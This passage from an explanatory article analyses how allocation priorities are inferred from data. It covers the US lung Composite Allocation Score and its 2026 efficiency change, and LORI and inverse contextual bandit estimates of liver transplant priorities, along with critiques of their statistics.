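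The 10% weight for efficiency matches the community's answer, and Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) also arrived at it by optimization in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*. Committees usually propose weights, simulate the results and revise. The team, which included researchers from MIT, instead had a user set targets for outcomes and an algorithm search for weights to meet them. In one demonstration, the user asked for the fewest deaths with a median travel distance of 200 nautical miles and no loss of access for children under 12. The algorithm's weights cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. When the team varied the distance limit, efficiency weights below about 10% increased travel distances without preventing many more deaths, while higher weights caused deaths to rise quickly.

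A weight chosen this way is set to produce an outcome. The 5% for blood type is roughly the number of points needed to bring transplant rates closer together, and it would change if the mix of donors changed, even if the committee valued fairness between blood types just as much.

The final simulations tested equal weights for the two survival measures against the old 2:1 ratio, with efficiency at 10%, 15% or 20%. Valapour and colleagues used candidates from 2018 and 2019. Four of the results, including those for the weights that the committee adopted, were:

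| | Old rule | Equal, efficiency 10% (adopted) | 2:1, efficiency 10% | Equal, efficiency 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 231 | 280 |
| Died within two years of transplant | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| Median distance (NM) | 195 | 353 | 345 | 236 |

All the points systems led to far fewer waiting-list deaths than the old rule. Of the two with efficiency at 10%, the one with the 2:1 ratio led to 29 fewer than the other. Its slightly higher death rate after surgery adds about 14 deaths among roughly 5,100 recipients, so by these totals it had slightly fewer deaths overall. Miller reports the opposite, that 25% for each measure gave the best combined survival, but that comparison covers only one year on the waiting list, which may explain the difference. The case for equal shares therefore seems to depend more on the value people placed on long-term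 survival than on the number of deaths prevented. The committee's answers had favoured urgency by nearly three to one.

### Why the columns are hard to compare

The CAS gives waiting-list survival and post-transplant survival equal weights, but it measures the first over one year and the second over five, so a day of each need not count equally. It rates each attribute from 0 to 100 and multiplies the rating by its weight. If both scales were linear, 25 points would come to 0.068 points a day over 365 days and 0.014 points a day over 1,825 days. A day of waiting-list survival would then count as much as five days of post-transplant survival, compared with two under the LAS. Need would therefore count for more per day, even though the ratio of the weights fell from 2:1 to 1:1.

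The actual urgency scale is a curve, so a day counts most for patients with the least time left. Patients' survival after a transplant can also differ by far more days over five years than over one. The higher daily rate therefore does not show that the CAS favours need more than the LAS did. In the simulations by Valapour and colleagues, transplant rates rose both for the neediest quarter of candidates and for the quarter with the best expected survival after surgery.

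Distance has a similar problem. The old rule's 81% depends on using the full range of distances, as Alcorn acknowledges. Using the middle range lowers it to 30%, which cuts the difference from the community's 10% from 71 points to 20. The community's figure was not tied to any range of distances. Respondents weighed treating the sickest first against efficient placement without knowing how much sicker one patient was or how much further the lungs would travel, so each had to imagine those differences.

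Some respondents imagined different choices from the ones intended. One took "harder to match" to mean a patient who had found a rare exact match. Another favoured the sickest candidate over a child because the child could survive until the next organ, so that answer is weak evidence of how the respondent valued either life. The question on post-transplant survival was about living at least one year, and several people commented that they would have answered differently for a longer period. One rejected the choice between urgency and survival, arguing that the critical value was the difference between survival with and without a transplant. That difference is benefit, which the exercise did not offer as an option.

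The respondents also did not have to run the system they were describing, and the same problem arises with a survey of Mexican residents about cash transfers. Alcorn told the committee not to treat the exercise as a public opinion survey and to read the comments alongside the ratings. OPO staff, who handle the logistics of placing organs, may have given efficiency more weight because they knew more about the costs involved or because it makes their own work easier, but their answers do not show which.

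### Results since 2023 and the change in 2026

OPTN compared the first year of the CAS with the year before. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting (16%), while deaths and removals for being too sick fell from 24 to 17 (29%). The new weights probably don't account for all of this improvement. The simulations, which held the supply of donors fixed, had predicted a lower transplant rate because less urgent patients would wait longer. The lung chapter of the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* shows that the supply of donors grew significantly, which would raise the rate under almost any rule.

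According to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, survival six months after surgery was the same as before the policy. That is reassuring about safety, but it can't show whether the points for five-year survival work. By then OPTN had also modified the blood type points, after which transplant rates for type O candidates rose. Women's adjusted transplant rate rose from 0.68 of men's to 0.84 in an analysis of 6,878 candidates, described in HealthDay's *Women Continue to Be Less Likely to Receive Lung Transplants Than Men*.

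Efficiency became the main dispute. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, linked the CAS to a rise in lungs going to patients out of the match run's order. About 15% of lungs in the 2024 data were allocated this way. The published weights did not determine who received these lungs, so an analyst who inferred weights from transplants instead of match runs would recover a mixture of the CAS and OPO staff's decisions.

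The lung committee met on November 17, 2025, to consider giving distance more weight. OPTN (2025) reports that twelve members recommended no change while they monitored the problem, which had recently eased. Asked to choose a fallback, nine picked a 15% weight for efficiency with a new distance scale, and three abstained. In simulations, this option shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and slightly raised waiting-list mortality, though within the margin of error. Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the 15% weight as an emergency action (OPTN, 2025).

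OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the revised weights. The weight on distance rose and every other weight shrank by the same proportion, so the two survival measures each went from 25% to 23.6% and the balance between them did not change. Distance gained more influence relative to both measures than the weights alone suggest, because points also fall more steeply between 400 and 1,000 NM on the new scale.

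The change is now in force. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* gave May 7, 2026, as the expected start date. Public comment came afterwards. ISHLT (2026), the international society for heart and lung transplant professionals, strongly opposed the new weights and argued that the evidence justified neither the change nor the way the board had made it. The new weights expire twelve months after taking effect unless the board makes them permanent or replaces them.

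## US livers in 2019: need ranked above benefit

The additive score for lungs could not represent the zone boundaries in the 2018 rule, because no amount of urgency could overcome them. Hüyük and colleagues developed Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference (LORI), which allows for such boundaries, and applied it to US liver transplants from 2019. They concluded that the system put need above benefit. They found that if one patient would die more than 65 days sooner than another without a liver, no difference in benefit could outweigh that.

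The liver data also differ from the lung rankings, which a computer produced before any hospital had responded to an offer. Hüyük and colleagues used the record of which patient received each liver, so their results reflect both the allocation rule and hospitals' decisions about individual organs.

### A threshold with errors

LORI models a chooser who ranks several reward functions by priority. The chooser compares two options on the first reward and moves on to the second only if the difference is too small to matter. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) describes a similar but deterministic rule, the lexicographic semiorder. In LORI, each step is probabilistic and each reward can combine several criteria.

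Some people seem to reason with thresholds. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tested its models on simulated decision-makers who used thresholds and other shortcuts that people described using when they chose between kidney patients. This does not show whether a national system with thousands of participants behaves the same way.

For two options x and y, LORI calculates three probabilities on each reward *i*:

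P(x better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

P(x worse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(x) − εᵢ)))

P(no significant difference) = 1 − P(x better) − P(x worse)

The threshold, ε, is the lead at which x has an even chance of counting as significantly better. As in the logistic choice model, α sets how sharply the probability responds to the rewards. With two rewards, the overall probability is:

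P(x chosen over y) = P(x better on r₁) + P(no significant difference on r₁) × P(x better on r₂)

Suppose x has a 50% chance of counting as better on the first reward, a 15% chance of counting as worse, and a 35% chance of no significant difference. Its overall chance of winning then ranges from 50%, if it is certain to lose on the second reward, to 85%, if it is certain to win there. A third reward would add another term, which applies only when there is no significant difference on the first two.

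The formula becomes the logistic choice model when there is one reward and the threshold is zero. With two or more rewards, it approaches a strict, error-free lexicographic order as ε shrinks to zero and α grows fast enough that αε also grows. Between these extremes, the formula leaves some probability for having no preference, when the options do not differ significantly on any reward.

Fitting works as it did for a single reward, except that the computer adjusts the thresholds along with the weights. The analyst does not have to specify which criterion comes first, because either one can end up dominating the first reward. However, the published algorithm starts from a single set of values, and its search can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

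### Circular preferences

The threshold rule in the opening example could rank three patients in a circle, and LORI can do the same. Hüyük and colleagues give an example with three options, setting α and ε to 1 for both rewards:

| Option | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | −0.6 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.6 | −2 |

X tends to beat Y because their gap on the first reward is below the threshold and X is well ahead on the second. Y tends to beat Z for the same reason. But Z tends to beat X because their gap of 1.2 on the first reward exceeds the threshold.

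Hüyük and colleagues' formula gives probabilities of 0.48 for X over Y, 0.48 for Y over Z, and 0.55 for Z over X, so only the last is above one half, though they state that all three are. The example still works because each preference is more likely than its reverse (0.42, 0.42 and 0.43, respectively). The remaining probability in each comparison is for no preference.

No single reward function can produce such a circle. If X's reward exceeds Y's by more than the threshold, and Y's exceeds Z's by more than the threshold, then X's exceeds Z's by more than twice the threshold. Strict lexicographic orders contain no circles, but some still cannot be expressed as a single reward when the criteria vary continuously. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which preferences over sequences of decisions require an ordered list of rewards instead.

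### A simulated test

Hüyük and colleagues first tried LORI on simulated chemotherapy, where they knew the true priorities. Treatment shrank a tumour but lowered the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated experts wanted the average count to stay above five and considered tumour size only once a course of treatment met that condition. The team generated 1,000 courses of treatment from clinicians who followed the best policy half the time and acted at random otherwise. The experts compared 1,000 pairs of these courses.

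LORI was compared with T-REX and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a single reward function from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. Its aim was for programs to outperform the people or programs they learned from, and on several video games and simulated robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as well as the best demonstration. It learns from pairs using the logistic choice model, so when the reward is a simple weighted sum, T-REX is the same method as in the four-patient example. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward from the clinicians' behaviour without using the experts' comparisons.

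| Method | Correct predictions of new comparisons | How often its treatment policy beat the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| LORI | 92.4% (± 2.7) | 71.5% |
| T-REX | 89.1% (± 0.6) | 65.7% |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% (± 1.0) | 65.6% |

The best possible policy beat the clinicians' policy 75.1% of the time, so the policy trained on LORI's rewards came close to the best possible result. But the experts' comparisons came from LORI's own formula, which gave LORI an advantage. The test shows that LORI can recover priorities of the kind it assumes. LORI was 3.3 points more accurate than T-REX, a lead not much larger than the variation between LORI's five runs.

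In a second test, the simulated experts used an additive score. T-REX predicted 97.0% of comparisons correctly and LORI 96.9%, so LORI's extra flexibility barely reduced its accuracy. LORI can therefore predict well even when the chooser has no order of priorities. With two rewards, it always returns an ordered pair, and only the fitted numbers can show whether the order matters. Nobody knew the true priorities for livers in advance, so the two-reward model had to be tested for accuracy against a single-reward model on the liver data.

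### The liver estimates

Hüyük and colleagues took OPTN records of patients on the liver waiting list in 2019 and kept those with enough data to estimate need and benefit. This left 4,070 patients and 3,942 donated livers. For each liver, they compared the recipient with the other patients in the sample who were waiting at the time, which gave 2,450,718 comparisons.

They forecast survival with Cox models, a standard way of relating patients' characteristics to their risk of death over time, and followed the method behind the UK's liver benefit score. The forecast without a transplant used age, sex, creatinine, bilirubin, INR and sodium. The forecast with a transplant also used other facts about the patient and the donor, so a patient's predicted benefit could differ from liver to liver.

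The main text describes need as the number of days a patient would survive without a transplant. Under that definition, a positive weight on need would favour healthier patients. According to the appendix, the team actually used the negative of that number, so patients with fewer days left have greater need.

With need and benefit in days and α fixed at 1, the single reward from T-REX was:

r = 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need

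LORI's two rewards were:

r₁ = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.8944

r₂ = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.8830

In the single reward, a day of need counts as much as about 1.6 days of benefit (0.0137/0.0086). Like the lung formula, the reward can also be written in terms of survival with a transplant (T) and without one (W), as 0.0086 × T − 0.0223 × W. In this form, a day of survival without a transplant offsets about 2.6 days of survival with one. The corresponding figures in the old lung formula were 1 and 2. The liver system therefore appears to have given need somewhat more weight, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the lung formula counted only days within one year.

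LORI's first reward depends almost entirely on need, and its second almost entirely on benefit. Dividing 0.8944 by 0.0139 gives a first threshold of 64.3 days of need, which Hüyük and colleagues report as 65. The second threshold is about 34 days of benefit.

Both rewards are linear, so only differences between patients matter. A 65-day gap counts the same whether two patients have 10 and 75 days left or 1,000 and 1,065. Most people would probably consider the first gap far more serious. Because MELD covers only the next 90 days, the system presumably treated the two gaps differently too.

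### One pair under both models

Suppose patient P would die 80 days sooner than patient Q without the liver, but would gain 300 fewer days from it. Under the single reward, the difference between them is:

0.0137 × 80 − 0.0086 × 300 = −1.484

P's chance of getting the liver ahead of Q is therefore 1 / (1 + e^1.484), or 0.18. Under LORI, the difference on the first reward is:

0.0139 × 80 − 0.0001 × 300 = 1.082

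This exceeds the threshold by 0.188, so P has a 0.55 chance of counting as significantly needier, a 0.12 chance of counting as significantly less needy, and a 0.33 chance of no significant difference. P has almost no chance on the second reward, because 300 days of benefit is nearly nine times that reward's threshold. P's overall probability therefore stays at 0.55. The single reward favours Q by more than four to one, while LORI slightly favours P.

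The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps in need, always with the needier patient gaining 300 fewer days.

| Gap in need (days) | Needier patient's chance, single reward | Needier patient's chance, LORI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 28% |
| 30 | 10% | 38% |
| 65 | 16% | 49% |
| 80 | 18% | 55% |
| 100 | 23% | 61% |
| 180 | 47% | 83% |
| 240 | 67% | 92% |

The models' predictions already differ in the top row, where the patients have equal need and one would gain 300 days more. LORI predicts that the patient with the larger benefit gets the liver in about 72% of such pairs, compared with 93% under the single reward. LORI's figure is lower because its first reward is so imprecise that it treats two equally needy patients as significantly different more than half the time, and in those cases benefit does not affect the choice. Anyone with access to the data could check which figure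 is closer to the actual rate.

### How firm the 65-day limit is

In the model Hüyük and colleagues fitted, a needier patient with a much smaller benefit has only an even chance of receiving the organ when the gap in need is 65 days. Without the small benefit term in the first reward, that chance reaches 75% at a gap of about 143 days and 90% at about 222. This is weaker than their claim that no benefit can outweigh a gap above 65 days, "guaranteeing that the patient with greater need will receive the organ".

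The threshold also rises by one day for every 139 days of extra benefit to the less needy patient. The table gives the extra benefit that patient would need for an even chance of getting the liver.

| Gap in need (days) | Extra benefit needed, single reward | Extra benefit needed, LORI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 | 50 |
| 60 | 96 | 87 |
| 65 | 104 | 136 |
| 70 | 112 | about 790 |
| 80 | 127 | about 2,200 |

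The two models give similar estimates of the extra benefit needed to offset a gap in need of up to about 60 days. Above 65 days, LORI's estimate rises steeply but remains finite. A patient with 70 days less need could have an even chance by gaining about 790 days more, a little over two years. Goudsmit and colleagues estimated average gains that varied widely with the MELD score, so differences that large are realistic. An 80-day gap would be much harder to overcome because it would take about six years of extra benefit.

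These larger figures depend on a weight of 0.0001, which is given to only one significant digit. The unrounded value could be from 0.00005 to 0.00015, so the benefit needed at 70 days could be from about 500 to 1,600 days. The weight is also uncertain because the computer search adjusted the logarithm of each weight, which keeps every weight above zero. If a zero or negative weight fit the data best, the search would still produce a very small positive number that depended partly on when it stopped.

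If the true weight were zero, no amount of benefit could move the threshold, which would partly support Hüyük and colleagues' reading, but the needier patient's chance at that threshold would still be one half. Both models also keep the weights positive, so neither could have shown that the system favoured patients with less to gain. The positive signs are therefore not evidence about the direction of its priorities.

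The main text and appendix give no error ranges or measures of accuracy for the liver estimates, so readers can't tell whether LORI predicts liver recipients better than the single reward does, or how much the 65-day figure might change with another year's data. The two models' predictions could be compared by fitting both to some of the livers and predicting the recipients of the others. A better fit to the same data would not be enough to show that LORI predicts better, because it has six adjustable numbers to the single reward's two and includes the single reward as a special case. Hüyük (2022) has published the code that produces both sets of estimates, but running it requires getting the transplant data from the OPTN.

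### Far fewer choices than comparisons

The 2,450,718 comparisons come from only 3,942 livers, an average of about 622 per liver. All the comparisons for one liver share the same recipient, so an error in that patient's forecast affects all of them.

In a lottery among 623 patients, each patient has a 1 in 623 chance of winning. An analyst who treats the result as 622 independent coin tosses, all won by the same patient, would put that chance at about 1 in 10^187. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) analyses the effect of breaking rankings into pairs and ignoring the dependence between them. When each record shows only the top choice from a group, the paper's bound on the error depends on the number of choices rather than the number of pairs. The liver data contain 3,942 choices, which produce 2.45 million pairs. Error ranges that treat those pairs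 as independent could be too narrow by a factor of about 25, the square root of 622.

The dependence does not necessarily bias the weights. Khetan and Oh describe conditions, including counting every pair within a choice equally, under which estimates from winner-against-loser pairs approach the true values as the number of choices grows. But they proved this for a model with a single score per item, so the result does not cover LORI's thresholds. They also recommend giving each pair less weight when a choice produces many pairs. Hüyük and colleagues counted all pairs equally, so a liver that arrived when 1,000 sampled patients were waiting had twice the influence of one that arrived when 500 were.

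The sample also seems to contain few patients who never received a liver. If each of the 3,942 livers went to a different person in the sample, about 97% of the 4,070 patients got one. The OPTN/SRTR annual report on livers for 2019 lists 13,093 adults on the waiting list at the start of the year and 12,767 new registrations. Of the 13,298 adults who left the list, 18.1% had died or become too sick for a transplant. Patients like these, for whom the balance between need and benefit had the worst consequences, must be almost absent from the comparisons. The estimates therefore mostly describe the order in which recipients got their livers.

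### Distance, blood type and exception points

Hüyük and colleagues treat everyone in the sample who was waiting when a liver arrived as a possible recipient, though in practice many were not. OpenAnesthesia's *Graft Allocation and Recipient Selection for Liver Transplantation* lists blood group, organ size and logistics among the factors that affect who gets the liver. Hüyük and colleagues use blood type compatibility only to forecast survival after a transplant. If a very ill patient does not get a liver because their blood type is incompatible, the model can count this as a choice against need.

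Neither reward includes distance, although the rule for most of 2019 gave priority to candidates in the donor's local area and region. According to OPTN/SRTR, the median MELD score at transplant ranged from 19 in the Arkansas area to 36 in New York. Because of the local priority, a patient in Arkansas could receive a liver while a much sicker patient in New York waited. Many comparisons of this kind would make need look less important than it was within each area. They would also blur the threshold, much as the lung zones blurred the fitted weight on distance.

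The geographic rule also changed briefly during the year. A system based on circles around the donor hospital took effect on May 14, but after a federal court order, UNOS, which ran the network, announced a return to the old boundaries on May 23 (*System notice*, 2019). The circles came back on February 4, 2020 (HRSA, *Liver policy*). Nearly all the choices behind the 65-day figure were therefore made under the old boundaries, which the OPTN has since abandoned.

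Exception points are another source of error. OPTN/SRTR reports that 28.0% of adult recipients in 2019 had them, including 17.7% who had them for liver cancer. The forecast of survival without a transplant uses laboratory results but no information about cancer, so cancer patients can look in the data like low-need patients who received livers. The study's stated filters would not have removed them.

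### How the forecasts favour need

Hüyük and colleagues measured need with much the same information that the allocation system used. Their forecast of how a patient would do without a transplant includes creatinine, bilirubin, INR and sodium, the four inputs to the version of MELD in use in 2019. A model that recovers a strong priority for need is therefore partly recovering the published formula, which makes the general finding believable but not very surprising. The threshold would be more informative, since no such number appears in the formula, but it is also less certain.

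Benefit is harder to forecast than need. Goudsmit and colleagues built separate models of survival with and without a transplant and tested how well each distinguished patients who died within five years from those who survived. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model for patients on the waiting list scored 0.86, while the one for transplant recipients scored only 0.62. If Hüyük and colleagues' forecasts had a similar weakness, their measure of benefit contained much more random error than their measure of need. Such error usually makes a criterion look less influential than it is, so it could partly explain why benefit ranked second.

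Transplants can also distort forecasts of how long patients would survive without one. The sickest patients tend to receive livers and leave the list, so there may be no record of how soon they would have died otherwise. When Goudsmit and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, the MELD score predicted death more strongly. The appendix to the LORI study describes Cox models without such a correction, so the study's forecasts may understate how quickly the neediest patients would have died. The real gaps in need would then be larger than the measured ones.

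Hüyük and colleagues present need and benefit as conflicting aims, but the two may rarely conflict among US liver patients, because average benefit rises with MELD score in those without liver cancer. The comparisons that reveal which aim takes priority could therefore be a small share of the 2.45 million.

### Offers and refusals

Hüyük and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for LORI to put need first because the allocation system considers need before benefit. The system offers each liver according to need, as measured by MELD, and clinicians can then decline it if they expect a later liver to benefit their patient more.

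The explanation fits the general result but doesn't explain a threshold. A clinician can decline a liver for a patient who is 20 days or 200 days needier than the next candidate, and either way the liver moves down the list. Refusals would therefore let less needy patients receive livers even when the gap in need is wide, which fits the gradual rise in LORI's probabilities better than it fits a guarantee at 65 days.

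Clinicians also weigh a different kind of benefit from LORI's second reward, which compares how much two patients would gain from the same liver. A surgeon deciding whether to decline a liver compares it with a future one for the same patient. For example, a surgeon might decline a poor liver for a patient who would gain three years from it but could expect to gain five from the next. The liver might then go to someone who would gain only two. By LORI's measure, the liver went to the patient with less benefit, even though the surgeon declined it because the first patient could expect to benefit more from a later one.

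Hüyük and colleagues did not use records of offers and refusals, so they could not tell whether a patient did not get a liver because the list ranked someone else higher or because a surgeon turned it down. Their estimates describe the combined result of these two stages.

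## US livers over 25 years: changing priorities and several choosers

The LORI estimates cover livers from a single year, so treating the priorities as fixed was reasonable. Over decades, priorities change with rules and medical knowledge. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) let the weights change from one liver to the next and estimated how they changed from 1995 to 2020. They still modelled the system as one chooser, although who receives a liver depends on a ranking, a hospital's decision to accept the liver and sometimes a procurement organization's decision to depart from the ranking.

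### A chooser who is still learning

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results, like a gambler trying different slot machines. In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees facts about each option before picking. For livers, the options are the patients waiting when an organ arrives, and the facts describe each patient and the match with the donor. The inverse problem is to work out, from the choices alone, what the agent believed at each point about how much each fact mattered.

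The model assumes that each choice does not affect the situation in which later choices are made. This is roughly true of the supply of donor livers but less true of the waiting list, because a patient who misses one liver is often still waiting, and sicker, when the next arrives.

The reward for giving a liver to patient *a* is a weighted sum of that patient's features, ρ · x(*a*). The agent does not know the true weights, so it represents its belief about them as a normal distribution. For each liver, it draws one set of weights ρ from that distribution and uses them to score every waiting patient. The scores determine each patient's chance of being chosen in the same way as for first place on a lung match run, except that the weights now vary over time. Hüyük and colleagues offer two versions of this model, which differ in how beliefs may change.

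The first version, Bayesian ICB, assumes that the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule after seeing each outcome, *r*. With a single feature, and with precision meaning one divided by the variance, the update is:

new precision = old precision + x²/σ²

new mean = (old precision × old mean + *r*x/σ²) / new precision

Here σ² is the variance of the random part of the outcome. Suppose the agent's belief about a weight has a mean of 0.2 and a precision of 25, σ² is 0.01, and a patient with a feature value of 0.5 produces an outcome of 0.3. That outcome alone suggests a weight of 0.6, also with a precision of 25. The new mean is therefore 0.4, halfway between the two, and the precision doubles to 50. Because precision only grows, each further outcome tends to move the belief less. This version suits an agent that gradually settles on an answer better than one that changes its mind after many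 years.

The analyst can't see the outcomes or the agent's beliefs. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true weights and the agent's first belief, then simulates many sequences of outcomes and beliefs that could have led to the recorded choices. It adjusts the guess to make those sequences more probable and repeats the process. This produces an estimate of how the agent's beliefs changed over time and of the true weights the agent was trying to learn.

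The second version, nonparametric ICB, drops the learning rule and lets the average belief, β, drift at random:

β(*t*) = β(*t* − 1) + a normally distributed step

The model estimates the path but not the true weights, because it makes no assumption about what the agent is learning from. With the settings in the study's appendix, a typical step is about 0.007 for each weight. Before any choices are taken into account, the model makes a sudden change of 0.07 about 10²¹ times less probable than the same change in 100 equal steps. Strong evidence in the choices can outweigh this, but if the evidence is weak, an overnight reform will look like a gradual change. That change may even appear to begin before the reform, since the estimate for each date also uses later choices.

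### Simulated agents

The team tested both versions using patient and donor features from real OPTN records, with simulated agents choosing the recipients. The true weights came from a regression on how long actual recipients survived. Each test used 500 livers, each with two possible recipients. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's average weights and the estimated ones, averaged over time.

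| Simulated agent | Equal weights assumed | One fixed set of weights | Bayesian ICB | Nonparametric ICB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights throughout | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Learns by Bayes' rule | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Switches suddenly halfway | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Learns at a steady rate | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Learns, then forgets | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

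Bayesian ICB was the most accurate method when the agent learned in the way the method assumes, or had nothing left to learn. When the agent switched weights suddenly, Bayesian ICB was barely more accurate than assuming equal weights, which were exactly right for the first half of that test, and Nonparametric ICB was much more accurate. In the last row, the methods that allow weights to change were barely more accurate than the one that doesn't, and the differences are close to the standard errors of about 0.01. Splitting the record into five periods and fitting each separately gave errors of 0.29 to 0.37, worse than a single fixed set of weights in every test, because each period contained only 100 choices.

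A further simulation imitated a policy change. For the first third of 2,500 decisions, simulated clinicians considered only waiting time. They then followed MELD exactly for the middle third and returned to waiting time for the last. The error was 0.308 for nonparametric ICB, 0.310 for a rival method that searches for the dates of sudden changes, and 1.158 for fixed weights. The first two methods tied, since the gap of 0.002 is far smaller than the variation between runs, although Hüyük and colleagues describe nonparametric ICB as more accurate.

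### What changed between 1995 and 2020

For the real transplant data, the team used nonparametric ICB. They kept transplants from adult donors to adult recipients with complete data, which left 31,059. From these they drew 2,500 at random, or about 100 for each year. For each one, they compared the recipient with two other patients who were waiting at the time. The eight features were blood type mismatch, age, creatinine, dialysis, INR, life support, bilirubin and the difference in weight between donor and patient.

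INR and creatinine were the least important features in 2000. Their importance rose after MELD was introduced in 2002, fell somewhat towards the end of the decade and rose again from 2015. Hüyük and colleagues connect the first rise to MELD, in which these two measurements have the largest weights. They attribute the fall to the growing use of exception points, which do not depend on laboratory results. The second rise coincided with a 2015 cap on those points, which was set at 34 for liver cancer.

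These changes are in each feature's share of importance, which the team calculated by dividing the size of its weight by the total for all eight features. A feature's share can therefore fall while its weight stays the same. If INR has a weight of 0.2 and the others total 0.8, its share is 20%. If the others rise to a total of 1.0, its share drops to 17%. The shares also don't show how well the eight features explain the choices. Waiting time, which mattered greatly before 2002, is not among the eight, so the shares for 2000 cover only the influence of the features that were included.

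The shares also do not separate need from benefit. A higher INR or creatinine indicates greater need on the MELD scale, so the rise after 2002 fits a shift towards need. But age, dialysis and life support can affect survival both with and without a transplant, so a heavier weight on any of them could reflect more concern for need, more concern for benefit or a new belief about how the feature affects survival.

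The word "belief" also fits the 2002 change poorly. Clinicians may have learned that waiting time predicted the risk of death poorly, but the choices changed largely because the network replaced the rule. The algorithm would estimate a similar path whether the clinicians' beliefs or the rule had changed.

### Does the history confirm the method?

The algorithm had no information about policy dates, so it could not have fitted its estimates to them. The formula specifies which features should gain weight and in which direction. INR and creatinine both gained weight in that direction after 2002, which is good evidence that the algorithm can detect a large change.

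Bilirubin is the third component of MELD, and its importance did not rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its smaller weight in the formula made its effect harder to see. The original formula multiplies the logarithm of bilirubin by 3.78, against 11.2 for INR. But bilirubin varies over a wider range, and a rise from 2 to 20 adds 8.7 points, while a doubling of INR adds 7.8. The smaller coefficient alone therefore does not explain a six-year delay. Hüyük and colleagues also suggest that patients became sicker in later years, which is possible, but they proposed this only after seeing the result.

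The later changes in INR and creatinine are weaker evidence than the first. The growth of exceptions was gradual, so it could explain a decline at almost any time in that decade. The 2015 cap has a specific date, but the event before it on the team's timeline, a revised policy for highly urgent cases, could also have raised the importance of INR and creatinine. The timeline marks seven events in 25 years. If they were evenly spaced, any turning point would fall within two years of an event.

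The study's appendix warns against this kind of reading. It says analysts should know the relevant dates beforehand, and that looking for trends and then explaining them "would not be valid use of the method". A stricter test would name the features, the direction of change and the date in advance, along with some features that should not change. Sodium would have been a good candidate for such a test, because it was added to the MELD formula after 2002 and should have had little weight until then.

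Another check is to predict choices left out of the estimation. Hüyük and colleagues argue that they could not hold back real choices for testing because the path depends on the full sequence. That is a problem for Bayesian ICB, in which every outcome affects the next belief, but the nonparametric version could estimate the path from nine of every ten livers and predict who received the tenth from the weights just before and after it.

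### Gradual drift and sudden shocks

Any method for changing priorities must decide how much change to allow. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, makes that decision explicit by choosing the weights θ for every period to minimise:

(total misfit to the choices) + λ × (total distance the weights move between periods)

A very large λ keeps the weights fixed across periods, and a λ of zero fits each period separately. If the formula squares the distance the weights move between periods, it penalises one jump of size 1 ten times as much as ten steps of 0.1 combined, so the estimates favour gradual change, as nonparametric ICB does. If it adds up absolute distances, the jump and the ten steps get the same penalty.

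Cha compared a method that links neighbouring periods with fitting each period separately and with keeping the weights fixed, using simulated allocation problems that included drift, noise and a sudden shock. In a benchmark loosely modelled on hospital capacity, the linked method had an average error of 1.32, about the same as the 1.30 from separate fitting. But the separate estimates moved 58 times as far in total as the true weights, while the linked ones moved 0.96 times as far. An analyst who fitted each period separately would have seen dozens of reversals that never happened. Fixed weights had an error of 1.78 and could not show any change.

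Cha's estimator, which processes choices as they arrive, had more difficulty with shocks. After the largest shock, it took about 146 periods to recover in the hospital benchmark. In a second benchmark, modelled on an electricity network, it had not recovered after 200 periods. Someone using such an estimator to audit a new allocation policy could conclude too early that the policy had failed. These simulations did not use transplant data, so the recovery times cannot be converted into months or numbers of livers.

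### From the ranking to the recipient

Both LORI and ICB start from the patient who received each liver. Qin, Imrie and colleagues (2021) report in *Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making* that hospitals turn down as many as half of the offers to the first patient on the list. These refusals can greatly affect who receives a liver. In a hypothetical example, the ranking always puts patient P, who has the greater need, above patient Q, but P's hospital accepts 30% of livers for P and Q's hospital accepts 80% for Q. P then gets 30% of the livers and Q gets 56%, which is 80% of those that P's hospital declines. The rest go to patients further down the list.

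Q gets 65% of the livers that go to either P or Q. A model fitted to recipients would therefore give Q the higher reward, which reflects who tends to get livers but misrepresents the official priorities, because the ranking preferred P every time. If hospitals are keener to accept livers for their sickest patients, a recipient model will make the opposite error and overstate the ranking's weight on need.

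The US also had 143 active liver transplant centres in 2024, according to Kwong and colleagues. A single set of weights for all of them describes an average that may not match any one centre's weights.

### Modelling surgeons separately

Qin and colleagues developed iTransplant to study the decision to accept or decline. They had records of 190,525 liver offers, including the declined ones. For patient X and a particular offer, the model is:

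P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ(X) · T))

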